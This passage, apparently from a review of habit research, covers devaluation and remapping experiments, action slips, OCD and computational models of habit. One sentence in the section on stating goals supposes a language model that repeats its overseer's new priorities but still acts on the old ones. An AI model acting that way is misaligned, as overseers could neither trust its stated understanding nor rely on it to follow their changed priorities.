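V is the rate of pressing for the prize that kept its value, and D is the rate for the devalued prize. The index is zero if devaluation made no difference and positive if people cut back more on the devalued prize. Seventy-one of the 107 students fell into a sensitive cluster, with clearly positive scores. The other 36 scored closer to zero, though most of their scores were positive too. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single cluster of goal-directed people, and this part of their prediction was wrong. But the sensitive cluster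 contained 40 of the 52 students with three days of practice and only 31 of the 55 with one day. If habit had already reached its maximum on the first day, the proportions should have been about equal, and more practice should not have made people more flexible.

When the researchers looked at individual students, they noticed a flaw in the index. A student who presses once every ten seconds for either prize, then stops pressing for the devalued one, has an index of 0.1. That is close to zero, so she may count as insensitive although she has adjusted completely. Some students in the lower cluster had never pressed for the devalued prize during the test.

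How much students still liked the devalued prize predicted whether they behaved as if by habit. After the announcement, they rated how pleasant they found each prize, and those with a larger gap between their two ratings changed their pressing more (correlation 0.32). The researchers also reanalysed the earlier data and found that the change in liking correlated with the change in pressing, at 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The drop in people's hunger did not predict their pressing in either set.

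Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, and the researchers had not planned the reanalysis in advance. Their experiment also had no group that ate to fullness, so they cannot be certain that fewer people were insensitive because the devaluation was better, rather than because the experiment used money instead of food or instructions instead of eating. They did not find the link with stress either. Still, the claim that habits form within a day looks weaker than its rival, because it treats an index near zero as a sign of habit, and many people score near zero for other reasons. For example, a student who misread the crisis message would rate gold as pleasant and keep pressing for it because she had the facts wrong, not out of habit.

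### Old responses under time pressure

Apart from those with shocks, noise and coins, these experiments let people press at their own pace. A habit could grow stronger with practice and still not show up in such a test, if people who have a moment to think can stop the habitual response before they make it.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 with what is now called the remapping test. Twenty-two people learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people learned the new rule in about 44 trials, compared with about 40 when they had barely practised the old rule, so by this measure four days of practice had left no habit.

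The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol appeared at an unpredictable moment between 1.2 seconds before that tone and the tone itself. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, although they had just shown that they knew the new rule. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, people pressed the old key no more often than they would by guessing, however long they had to prepare.

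Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The symbol prompts the person to prepare the old response, which is ready at a time T-old. Working out the new response takes longer, and when it is ready, at T-new, it replaces the old one. A person who has to move at time *t* makes the old response only if the first has happened and the second has not, which gives a probability of about

P(T-old < *t*) × P(T-new > *t*)

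leaving aside guesses and lapses. Suppose, for illustration, that after 0.45 seconds the old response is ready on 90% of trials and the new one on 40%. The person then makes the old response on about 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, of trials. After a full second the second factor is close to zero and the habit disappears from view, although the person still prepares the old response every time.

In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and 20,000 trials. They made more old responses than the four-day group when they had little time to respond, but not when they had longer. The model could account for the increase by assuming only that the old response became ready sooner. On this view, four days had been enough to create the habit, and further practice mainly made it faster, so it was more likely to appear before the new response took over.

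Several other groups have reproduced the main finding, which is robust evidence that practised responses outlast the rule that made them correct. The remapping test changed which key was right, as when "recommend" starts to release money that it used to send for review. People still wanted to be right, whereas devaluation makes an outcome unwanted. A separate test is needed to show whether people are equally slow to respond to a change in what they want.

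### The two tests side by side

Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave people identical practice and then one of two tests. Participants played a character who liked meeting people and being in nature, and who could do both by volunteering for four organisations, shown as coloured buildings. They learned whether to phone each organisation or cycle to it. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape, depending on the building. Everyone made 1,440 choices over six sessions.

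On the seventh day, both groups had to respond in time with a tone, which left them 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare. Twenty-nine people took the devaluation test. The researchers told them that Sam was now bored with faces, or with landscapes, and that they should not respond to the two buildings that led there. Another 28 took the remapping test, in which two of the buildings now preferred the other kind of contact.

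The remapping group behaved much as Hardwick's participants had. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they chose correctly on 89% of trials for the unchanged buildings and 64% for the changed ones. Old responses were 19 percentage points less common with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare, and 28 points less common at the longest times.

The devaluation group did the opposite, pressing more for the outcome Sam was bored with when they had more time to prepare. With 0.8 to 1.1 seconds, they pressed for it 6.6 percentage points more than at the shortest times. This is hard to explain as a fast habit that slower thinking corrects. However, two participants pressed contrary to the instructions throughout. Without them, the increase at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds fell to 3.4 points, and the increases at other preparation times were no longer significant.

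Hesitation also distorted the picture. When people had very little time they often made no response at all, even on 21.5% of trials for outcomes Sam still wanted. Someone who hesitates over everything will press rarely for the unwanted outcome too, and will look well controlled. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated a habit index:

1 − (share of wanted trials with a press − share of unwanted trials with a press)

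If two people each press on 10% of unwanted trials, but one presses on 60% of wanted trials and the other on 95%, their indices are 0.50 and 0.15, and only the second person clearly distinguishes between the outcomes. On this measure, more preparation time reduced habit-like responding in both tests. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, the index fell from 0.38 to about 0.32 in the devaluation group and from 0.50 to about 0.10 in the remapping group, for which the researchers calculated it from correct and old responses.

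So the direction of the effect in the devaluation test depended on the calculation and, in part, on two of the 29 people. The difference in effect size between the tests was much larger and depended less on such choices. The experiment also had no group with little practice, so it cannot establish that practice caused any of the slips. Because there were only two possible responses, a random error in the remapping test looks the same as an old habit, and the two groups were recruited separately.

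Rafei and colleagues also found that the devaluation group became worse with practice at saying which building led to which kind of picture, which the race between fast and slow responses does not explain. People answered 93% of these questions correctly after the first lesson, but only 79% after six sessions in which they had earned those pictures hundreds of times. The researchers corrected the mistakes before the test, but people who had known less still tended to have a higher habit index. This link was significant only without the two participants who had ignored the instructions.

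This forgetting is understandable, because participants earned the same points whether a building led to faces or a landscape, and could do well without paying attention to the pictures. Jan De Houwer and colleagues had already warned about this weakness in human devaluation tests. A person who wants points and knows which response earns them is acting towards a goal, but she will fail a test that treats landscapes as her goal. This forgetting differs from the loss Dickinson proposed for rats, which is that they come to doubt that their action causes the food at all.

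Other comparisons also suggest that these tests measure more than one thing. Du and Haith (2025) found much stronger signs of habit after a day's practice when people had to replace a response than when they had to withhold it. They detected an effect of long practice on withholding only with associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. When Martínez-López and colleagues gave people both the remapping test and a measure of how much they slow down when switching responses, the two scores did not correlate.

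Practice nevertheless seems to affect that slowing when an outcome's value changes. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, had 33 people feed pictures of cookies to one of two aliens. The right alien for each cookie earned them gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the wrong one earned a coin worth 5. Over three days, some cookies appeared three and a half times as often as others. Then either gold or diamonds became worthless, so for the affected cookies people did better to choose the alien they had learned to avoid. Relative to their performance in training, they switched correctly less often, and more slowly, with the heavily practised cookies than with the others.

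This test combines a changed value with a changed response, which may be why it succeeded where others failed. But people had also become faster with the practised cookies during training, so some of the extra slowing may only reflect a faster starting point. Brain scans during training showed more activity in the posterior putamen for the practised cookies when the researchers confined their search to the striatum. People with more activity there later slowed down more, but this correlation (0.48) was not significant after correction for the number of brain regions examined. In a separate group of 26 people, magnetic stimulation over the left premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, improved performance. It did so both during training and after devaluation, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to better control over habits in particular.

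### Whether a persistent act serves a goal

A disagreement about what a habit is lies behind these experiments. Wendy Wood, Asaf Mazar and David Neal hold that a familiar situation brings up the practised response directly, bypassing the person's goals, though those goals can still stop it. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that goals drive habitual behaviour as they do any other behaviour. On their view, someone who persists either still wants something that the act brings or has not yet taken in that the act no longer brings it. De Houwer and his colleagues interpret most laboratory evidence for human habits in a similar way.

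Within their limits, the snack and money experiments support the second view. People who kept pressing tended to still like the outcome, and in Rafei's experiment they tended to know less about which outcome each response produced. The second view also fits well with smokers who work for a cigarette they will enjoy tomorrow. But Wood and her colleagues accept that people with enough time can override a habit, so it does not count against them that extra practice changed nothing in these tasks.

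Evidence from outside the laboratory better supports the view that practice makes behaviour insensitive to its goals. De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people received stale popcorn. In a cinema, those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no difference. The persistence therefore depended on the familiar place, which few of the rat experiments checked. Someone who thinks the eating was still goal-directed could reply that popcorn at a film serves purposes besides taste, such as keeping one's hands busy, that don't apply in a meeting room.

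The old responses between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds are harder for the goal-driven view to explain, because participants knew the new rule, wanted to follow it, and gained nothing from the old key. Buabang, De Houwer and others have proposed that such slips are still goal-directed, because a person short of time wants the right answer but momentarily acts on an outdated belief about how to get it, like the driver who turns left because she has forgotten her new job. The remapping test cannot distinguish this from a response that involves no belief, since either way the person presses the old key when rushed and stops making the error when she has more time.

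Changing what people want, under the same time limit, would show whether the old response is aimed at an outcome or produced by the symbol alone. If it is aimed at an outcome, people should make it less often when they have come to dislike that outcome, even with 0.4 seconds to prepare. If the symbol alone produces it, they should make it just as often. Rafei's devaluation test had the right timing, but it required people to withhold a response, and it did not measure whether they had stopped wanting the faces or landscapes. The researchers recommend testing the same people on both replacing a response and withholding it, after a little practice and after a lot.

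## Action slips: when the practised act replaces the intended one

Errors like those in Hardwick's experiment also happen outside the laboratory, to people who are not in a hurry. An action slip is an unintended act, usually a practised one, that someone performs in place of the act she intended. William James gave the classic example in 1890. Very absent-minded people had gone to their bedrooms to dress for dinner, taken off one garment after another and finally got into bed. Undressing was the right first step, but later in the evening it usually led to bed, and they followed that habit.

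In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason distinguishes slips from mistakes. In a slip, the plan was sound but the person's actions departed from it. In a mistake, she did what she planned but the plan was inadequate. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 makes a slip. A doctor who treats a feverish child for flu during an epidemic, and overlooks the signs of meningitis, makes a mistake. The driver who turned left made a mistake if she had forgotten her new job and meant to go to the old office, but a slip if she meant to go to the pool and her mind wandered at the junction.

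A slip is also different from a habit, although habits cause many slips. A slip is a single event, whereas a habit is a lasting disposition that can exist for years before it causes a slip, as the driver's did.

### Schemas and capture errors

Donald Norman, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to explain why slips take the forms they do. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he examined about 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection and the rest from other people's, including Reason's.

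He proposed that schemas control action. A schema, in his sense, is an organised piece of knowledge that can direct a sequence of movements. An intention such as driving home is a parent schema, which activates child schemas for parts of the job, such as braking and following the route. Each schema has a level of activation, roughly how ready it is to run, and a set of triggering conditions, the circumstances that should set it off. The actual circumstances need not match these conditions exactly, and the more active a schema is, the looser the match can be.

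Once a skilled person has formed an intention, the child schemas mostly run without further attention. This is why Norman could drive home from the university while talking to a passenger, and also why, in his example, he could set out for the fish shop and arrive home without any fish. The two routes were almost identical, so going to the shop meant adding one schema, for the turn off his usual road. If that schema was not active enough when he reached the turn, he would miss it and carry on home.

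Norman calls it a capture error when a frequent or well-learned sequence of actions takes over from a rarer one that resembles it, often because the two begin in the same way. One person who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". Another passed through the back porch on the way to get the car out and stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket.

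Norman sorts slips by the stage at which they arise, and capture errors are one kind among several:

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misjudges the situation (mode error) | Typing text into an editor that is waiting for a command |
| Forming the intention | The intention is too vague to pick out the right object (description error) | Throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
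| Activating schemas | A more familiar sequence takes over (capture error) | Undressing for dinner and getting into bed |
| Activating schemas | Something in view sets off the wrong act | Dialling the number on a nearby door instead of a telephone number |
| Activating schemas | The intention fades | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
| Triggering schemas | An act comes at the wrong time, or two acts merge | A runner counting her steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |
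| Triggering schemas | An act never starts | Forgetting to stop at the bank on the way to work |

Norman admits that most slips have several causes. When one person picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in", Norman thought it could be a mode error, a description error or a capture error. His scheme works well for describing slips afterwards, but it would not have helped anyone predict this one. His account of capture errors is more definite, because it implies that the intruding act should be one the person performs often.

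### Reason's diaries

Reason became interested in slips one afternoon in the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into a teapot. He had been making tea when the cat arrived and cried for food. As he recalls in *From little slips to big disasters*, he even gave the spoon the flick needed to dislodge cat food.

Reason then asked volunteers to keep diaries of actions that had not gone as they intended. *‘Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!’*, a doctoral thesis on slips (Clark, 2010), reports that 35 people recorded 433 slips over two weeks in the first study, published in 1977, and that 63 people took part in the second. The second group also described what they had intended, their state of mind and their surroundings. Reason sorted the errors into repeated steps, omitted steps, actions on the wrong object, and intrusions, in which an inappropriate act enters the sequence.

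Participants in the first study averaged about 0.9 slips a day. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, Jonsdottir, Adolfsdottir and colleagues (2007) found almost the same rate when 189 volunteers kept diaries for a week and recorded an average of 6.4 slips each. The true rate is probably higher, since people can record only the slips they notice.

About 40% of absent-minded slips, the largest group, were what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, where the person carried out a complete, well-organised sequence from another activity. The diarists rated that activity as one they had done often and recently, in similar places and with similar movements and objects, which fits Norman's account of capture. Other slips came from losing one's place in a sequence or from mixing up two tasks, as when a man finished a telephone call, walked over to greet visitors with his hand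 outstretched, and said "Smith speaking".

Reason found that slips were most likely in familiar, unchanging surroundings, such as kitchens and offices, and during well-practised tasks. Typically, a worry or distraction had taken up the person's attention at a choice point, where a practised sequence of actions can continue in several familiar ways. Between choice points, the sequence needs little attention. Reason argues that at a choice point a person needs attention to hold back the familiar continuations she does not want, and that if her attention is elsewhere, one of them may take over.

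The diaries are weaker evidence for this than they seem. People spend most of the day in familiar places doing familiar things, so they would record most of their slips there even if the risk each time was small. The same problem affects a diary study by Williamson and Barrow, which TU Wien's *Stumbled upon another interesting study* (2024) summarises. People made more route-finding errors in familiar surroundings than in unfamiliar ones, but they presumably made more journeys there too. And someone who has just put cat food in a teapot will naturally conclude that she was not paying attention, even if she was paying as much attention as usual.

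Clark also describes an experiment by Botvinick and Bylsma that complicates the idea of the choice point. They asked people to make fifty cups of coffee and sometimes interrupted them. Interruptions in the middle of a step, such as adding sugar, did at least as much harm as interruptions at the end of a step, when people have to decide what to do next. People may therefore lose track of the task well before they reach the choice point.

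The number of slips also does not simply grow with practice. In the 2007 diary study, older people reported fewer slips than younger ones, although they had presumably practised their routines for longer. Older adults also made fewer slips in Clark's laboratory, apparently because they worked more slowly.

Reason lists a change of goal and a change in local conditions among the situations that invite habit intrusions. The driver on her way to the pool has a new goal. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales had his usual goal, but he was driving a double-decker on a route where he normally drove a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. If somebody had asked him a minute earlier what kind of bus he was driving, he would surely have answered correctly.

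### The slips-of-action task

Researchers can't establish from a diary what a person knew just before she slipped, but in the slips-of-action task, which De Wit's team used in their coin experiment, they can check beforehand that she knows the new goal. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018), in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation*, ran a four-step version in a brain scanner, using pictures of fruit.

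1. The participant sees a box with a fruit on the outside, such as an orange, and presses a left or right key. The correct key earns points and reveals another fruit inside, such as a pear. She learns six such boxes over 144 trials.
2. She sees the six inside fruits for five seconds, with a red cross through two of them. Collecting either of these will now cost her points.
3. She sees the six fruits again in a different order and has to pick out the two with crosses. If she gets it wrong, she goes back to the previous step.
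4. The boxes appear one at a time, for 1.5 seconds each. She should press the usual key if the fruit inside still earns points and do nothing if it doesn't. She gets no feedback. After 24 trials, the researchers cross out a different pair of fruits.

If pears are crossed out and a participant still presses the usual key for the orange box, which contains pears, she has slipped. Watson and colleagues had usable data from 23 people. The median participant slipped on 5 of the 72 trials that called for no response. Everyone slipped at least once, and one person slipped 47 times. Their knowledge of the boxes was nearly perfect. Median accuracy was 97% in extra blocks where every fruit was valuable, and the median score was 100% when the researchers later asked which boxes, keys and fruits went together.

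The time limit is meant to favour a fast link between box and key over slower thinking about what is inside the box. The reaction times only partly fit this, because people took longer to press for a worthless fruit than for a valuable one. They may have been torn between pressing and holding back. But some may have forgotten which fruits had crosses, since the check came before each block of 24 trials, not before each trial.

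Practice seems to have surprisingly little effect on action slips in the laboratory. Wood and Mitchell (2025), in *Action Slips*, taught students to move a joystick one way on a green screen to earn points for jellybeans and the other way on a blue screen to earn points for Pringles. In the test, a picture first showed which snack to work for. The screen then changed colour to signal when to move, and the students had been told to ignore which colour it was. They still made more errors when the colour belonged to the other snack. This effect was about as large after 24 practice trials as after 240, with 66 students in each group, and the data were about five times more probable if practice made no difference to the effect than if it did.

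In another experiment, Wood and Mitchell showed both snacks with a cross over the worthless one, and the effect of colour was no longer significant. They argue that these results challenge the idea that slips come from stimulus–response links built up by repetition. But they had excluded everyone who scored below 80% in the test, in case those students had misunderstood the instructions. This removed 39 of the 171 students in the practice experiment, possibly including those with the strongest habits. Laboratory slips and everyday ones may also have different causes. Reason's diarists were falling back on things they did all the time, while some of these students had seen each colour only about a dozen times.

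### Strong habits or weak control in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have unwanted thoughts that keep returning, and feel driven to repeat acts such as checking a lock. Many know that the door is locked but check it again anyway. In 2011, Claire Gillan and colleagues published results from people with OCD on the slips-of-action task. Watson and colleagues cite these results as evidence that such patients rely on habits.

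Like rats that keep pressing a lever for devalued food, the patients may have unusually strong habits or weak goal-directed control. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, acknowledge that devaluation tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

To get round this, they studied how people learned before the devaluation. Ninety people recruited online chose repeatedly between two pictures, A and B. Each picture led to its own box on 70% of trials and to the other picture's box on 30%, and the boxes sometimes contained a coin. Suppose a woman chooses A, lands in B's box and finds a coin. She will choose A again if she just repeats whatever was rewarded, but she will switch to B if she uses what she knows about where each picture usually leads, because B is more likely to take her back to that box.

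The participants played this game for gold coins and, with different pictures, for silver ones. After 200 trials, one kind of coin became worthless, so every further choice in that game wasted a cent. People who had made more use of the routes were better at stopping, but the strength of their tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not predict whether they stopped.

If the same holds for OCD, patients who persist may do so because they plan less, not because their habits are stronger. But this experiment didn't test patients, and Gillan and colleagues still refer to accumulating evidence that excessive habit learning is central to the disorder.

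Watson's scans suggest that a person with ordinary habits who knows what she wants may also slip because she is poor at resolving conflict between her habits and her goals. Boxes containing worthless fruit activated brain areas involved in handling such conflict, including the anterior cingulate cortex. Slips were associated with more activity in the premotor cortex and cerebellum, which the researchers link to habit. People with more activity during training in the caudate and parts of the prefrontal cortex, which the researchers link to goal-directed control, later did better in the test. The researchers left the two people who had slipped 40 and 47 times out of that last comparison, so it applies to people who slip fairly rarely. Patients may slip for other reasons.

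### Being able to state the goal

Everyone in Watson's experiment had to pick out the two worthless fruits before each block, so this check could not distinguish the person who went on to slip once from the person who went on to slip 47 times. However, picking out pictures is easier than knowing how to respond to them. The researchers excluded two people who had faced the same check but pressed for everything because they did not understand the task.

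Rehearsing a new goal may not prevent slips. Clark describes an experiment by Betsch and colleagues (2004) in which people developed a routine for making certain decisions and then intended to change it. Under time pressure, they often made the old choice, even after deliberating about the new intention and rehearsing it.

Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote someone who planned to lock the door but leave the chain off, then locked the door and put on the chain, "all the while thinking that it wasn't what I wanted to do". De Houwer's explanation, that people who slip are briefly acting on an outdated belief, does not fit this account well, because the person had the right goal in mind throughout. This is only one anecdote, though, and people can be wrong about the order of their own thoughts.

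Asking someone about her goal can show that she doesn't know it, in which case her error is a mistake rather than a slip. A correct answer shows that she knows the goal, but it isn't evidence that she will act on it when a familiar situation prompts the old response. Similarly, a language model might accurately repeat its overseer's new priorities and then give the verdict it would have given under the old ones.

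## What is stored when behaviour becomes automatic

Someone who knows her new goal but still performs the old act must be acting on something stored through practice that does not include the goal. Theorists disagree about what is stored. Several have written their answers as rules that a computer can simulate. These rules are easy to compare because each must specify what the learner stores from its experience. When something the learner did not store changes, the learner behaves as before until new experience corrects it.

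Of the learners in this section, a planner stores the most. It has a map of which action leads to which situation, and a separate record of how good each result is now. To choose, it follows the map from its current situation to the possible results and compares them, so a change to the map or the record affects its next choice. But the number of paths grows quickly with each further step, so planning takes time and memory, and long searches are prone to error. The other learners avoid this search by storing an answer in advance.

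### One number for each action

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that habits come from cached values. The learner stores one estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the usual rule for updating it:

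Q ← Q + η × [r + γ × Q(next) − Q]

Q is the cached value of the action just taken and r is the reward it brought. Q(next) is the highest cached value among the actions now available, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate η sets how far this difference moves the estimate.

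Suppose pressing a lever has a cached value of 1.0 for a rat, and resting is worth 0.2. While the lever is away, the food makes the rat ill, so a pellet is now worth 0. When the lever returns, a rat that plans works out that pressing leads to a pellet worth 0, and rests at once. A rat that relies on the cached value compares 1.0 with 0.2 and presses. The cached value changes only when the rat presses and gets a result, so it would otherwise stay at 1.0.

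If the lever delivers the spoiled pellets again, each press cuts the value by 10%, to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. The value is 0.206 after 15 presses and falls below the value of resting only on the 16th, when it reaches 0.185. In an extinction test, presses bring nothing, which is also worth 0, so the value falls at the same rate. It falls just as fast for a rat whose food is still good, so a researcher who compares the two rats finds no difference.

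The correction takes longer when the rat has to do something else before it eats, such as walk to the food tray. The value of pressing then changes only in response to the cached value of going to the tray, which has to fall first. With the same numbers and no discount for delay, the value of pressing would not drop below 0.2 until the 29th press, assuming the rat collected and ate the food every time.

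### Predictions of what comes next

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a compromise between a full map and a single number. The learner stores how often it expects to visit each later situation, starting from the present one. It stores separately how good each situation is, and multiplies the two when it needs a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to situation s′ after situation s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the current worth of s′. The sum covers all situations. If a pellet loses its worth, R changes, and every value that depends on pellets changes with it. *Reward Bases*, a study of how animals could learn about several kinds of reward, describes this recalculation as trivial because M is already stored. But the learner does not store the individual steps, so it cannot work out what follows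 when one of them changes.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that distinguishes the three kinds of learner. People first see two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. For example, stimulus 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which gives 10 points, while 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which gives 1 point. People then see the sequences only from 3 or 4 onward, with either the rewards or the routes swapped. If the rewards are swapped, 5 gives 1 point and 6 gives 10. If the routes are swapped, 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, but 5 and 6 keep their original rewards. Finally, people say whether they would rather start from 1 or 2.

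After either change, 2 is the better start, and a planner chooses it. A learner with cached values keeps choosing 1 in both cases, because it has not been back to 1 or 2 since their values changed. A learner with a successor representation switches to 2 when the rewards swap. When the route swaps, it still expects 1 to lead to 5, which is still worth 10 points, so it chooses 1.

People resembled this third learner. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people have difficulty when the route changes, and that they called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". People might have learned the new order of events less well than the new reward, so the evidence would be stronger if the two were known to be equally easy to learn.

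The stored predictions also depend on the learner's own past choices. Suppose a corridor leads to a room with two doors, and the learner has always taken the left door because it had the larger reward. If the reward behind the right door becomes enormous, a learner already in the room will take the right door. But a learner in the corridor still expects to take the left door, so it will undervalue entering the room.

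A successor representation cannot explain Adams's overtrained rats, since a rat that had one would stop pressing for spoiled food. But it would judge poorly whether pressing still produced the food. In Perez and Dickinson's terms, its desires would be current, but its beliefs about what pressing does might be out of date.

### Strength without value

For Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, a habit involves no estimate of reward, either current or old. Each response has a strength in each situation, which grows when the animal makes that response there:

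H ← H + α × (a − H)

Here, *a* is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others it could have taken, and α is a learning rate. With α at 0.1, the habit strength of an action the animal takes every time rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.81 after sixteen. The rule has no term for reward, so reward affects habit strength only indirectly. A separate goal-directed system leads the animal to repeat rewarded actions, and the rule strengthens any action the animal repeats.

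When the lever delivers spoiled pellets again, the cached-value theory predicts that the value of pressing falls with each press, while the value-free theory predicts that the habit grows stronger, because each press is another repetition. Bad results alone can't weaken a value-free habit, so something else has to make the animal act differently until the new response becomes the stronger one. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), which includes interviews with Shenhav and Ludvig, likewise reports that if habits depended mainly on value, learning that an outcome's value had changed should be enough to change them. The original study was a computer simulation, so the evidence had to come from elsewhere.

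The theories also disagree about repetition when value stays constant. A cached value settles at the reward the action brings, so further practice adds nothing once the value is accurate. Habit strength instead depends on how often the animal has chosen the action in that situation, however small the reward. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made certain responses while either holding the responses' value constant or varying it separately. They submitted their plan for review before collecting the data. People who had chosen a response more often in training showed a stronger habit in the test, and this habit strength was largely unrelated to measures based on value.

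Two further studies support the view that reward is unnecessary. In *The Law of Recency*, people came to associate stimuli with responses although no response earned a reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports that people tend to repeat their past choices, independent of past reward, and that goals influence people's choices less as they repeat them. These are short laboratory tasks, though, and neither result establishes that the tendency would persist if the outcome became worthless.

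Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, applied a similar rule to toothbrushing outside the laboratory, in which habit strength grows with each repetition and decays at a separate rate. In one study of 40 people and another of 79, they put motion sensors on people's toothbrushes for about three weeks while encouraging them to brush twice a day. Habit strength calculated from past brushing predicted future brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits did and, in the larger study, better than a simple count of past brushing did. Because brushing remained useful throughout, the studies tested how a habit grows but not whether it would outlast its purpose.

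### Whole sequences as single actions

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, suggest that with practice, people come to choose sequences of actions instead of single steps. At first, a person chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. As she practises, steps that always follow each other fuse into one chain, which she chooses as a whole for its usual final result. She still plans, but only by comparing chains. Her planning leaves out what happens inside a chain, so if something there loses its value, she makes the same choice as before.

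They tested this with 15 people, who each played 270 rounds of a game like the one Gillan and colleagues used. Each first choice, A or B, usually led to its own slot machine, but on about 30% of trials it led to the other one. The player then pulled one of the machine's two arms. Suppose a player chooses A, pulls the right arm of the first machine and wins. Next time, she chooses A again but lands on the second machine, whose best arm is unrelated to the first machine's. People still tended to pull the right arm again, as if they had launched "A, then right" as one action. They did this only if they had also repeated their first choice, so a general preference for right arms does not explain it.

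People who choose in chains also repeat a first choice that was just rewarded, even when it led by chance to a machine it rarely leads to. Researchers usually take this repetition as a sign of cached values, but Dezfouli and his colleagues report that models with chains fitted the players' choices better than models with cached values.

Chains also explain why a learner carries on with a sequence even when the situation changes. Cached values don't explain this, because a learner who consults one at every step responds to each new situation. Dezfouli and colleagues cite monkeys that had learned to press buttons in a fixed order for a reward, and that finished the sequence even when the reward came early. They explain strong habit intrusions in the same way, as when someone who only meant to take off his shoes takes off his socks too.

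Joining two steps is safe when the second is usually right whatever the first produced. It saves time but, on average, loses some reward because the result of the first step goes unchecked. A rat with one lever always goes to the tray, eats, and then presses again. Going to the tray and the next press can therefore fuse into a chain, with the food in the middle. With two levers, the next press varies, so the chain should not form.

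This led to the prediction that the chains should break up into separate actions during the extinction test, because saving time no longer earns the rat anything once food stops coming. The researchers trained 20 rats to press for sugar solution until each had earned about 450 rewards, then made half of them ill after drinking it. In the first five minutes of the test, the two groups pressed equally often, as expected of overtrained rats. In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed significantly less. The researchers acknowledge that the missing food could instead have affected the rats by signalling that their circumstances had changed. The result is evidence that the rats still knew what the lever produced, but any theory in which planning returns when rewards become rare could explain it.

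### A default that leaves out the goal

In Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, the habit is a policy with a limit on its complexity. Their simulated agent has two neural networks. One, the default policy π₀, proposes an action. The other, the control policy π, can accept the proposal or override it, and always makes the final choice. Training adjusts both to maximise

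E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the agent's expected reward. L(π₀) is the complexity of the default, roughly the amount of information its weights must hold. L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from the default, and λ sets how much the two penalties count against reward. The idea comes from data compression, where a good description of many observations is a short general rule plus a short list of exceptions.

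The researchers measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies π by the logarithm of π/π₀ for each possible action and adds up the results. Suppose the agent would do best to press a lever only 10% of the time. The penalty for doing so is about 0.37 if the default is to press 50% of the time, but about 1.76 if long practice has raised the default to 90%. An agent with a strong default therefore needs a larger gain in reward to make changing its behaviour worthwhile.

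Both networks receive the same information, including the current goal, but the default network learns to ignore the goal. The researchers trained an agent to go to one of two places, with a cue showing which one, and made one place the goal more often. With both networks, the agent could reach either place. When they removed the control network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the more frequent place, as the driver did when she headed for her old office. Storing the cue's meaning in the default network would have made that network more complex, so the control network handled the exceptions instead.

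Moskovitz and colleagues then simulated contingency degradation, in which reward stops depending on pressing. After brief training, the agent soon pressed less. The longer it had trained, the more slowly it adjusted, because the default had come to copy the control policy and the control policy was now penalised for departing from it. Removing the default reduced the delay, much as inactivating the dorsolateral striatum helped Yin's rats to adapt. The researchers cite the omission experiment by Dickinson and his colleagues among the rat results with this pattern, but their simulation does not include pressing that loses the agent food. It also omits the most common test of habit, in which food becomes disgusting between training and test.

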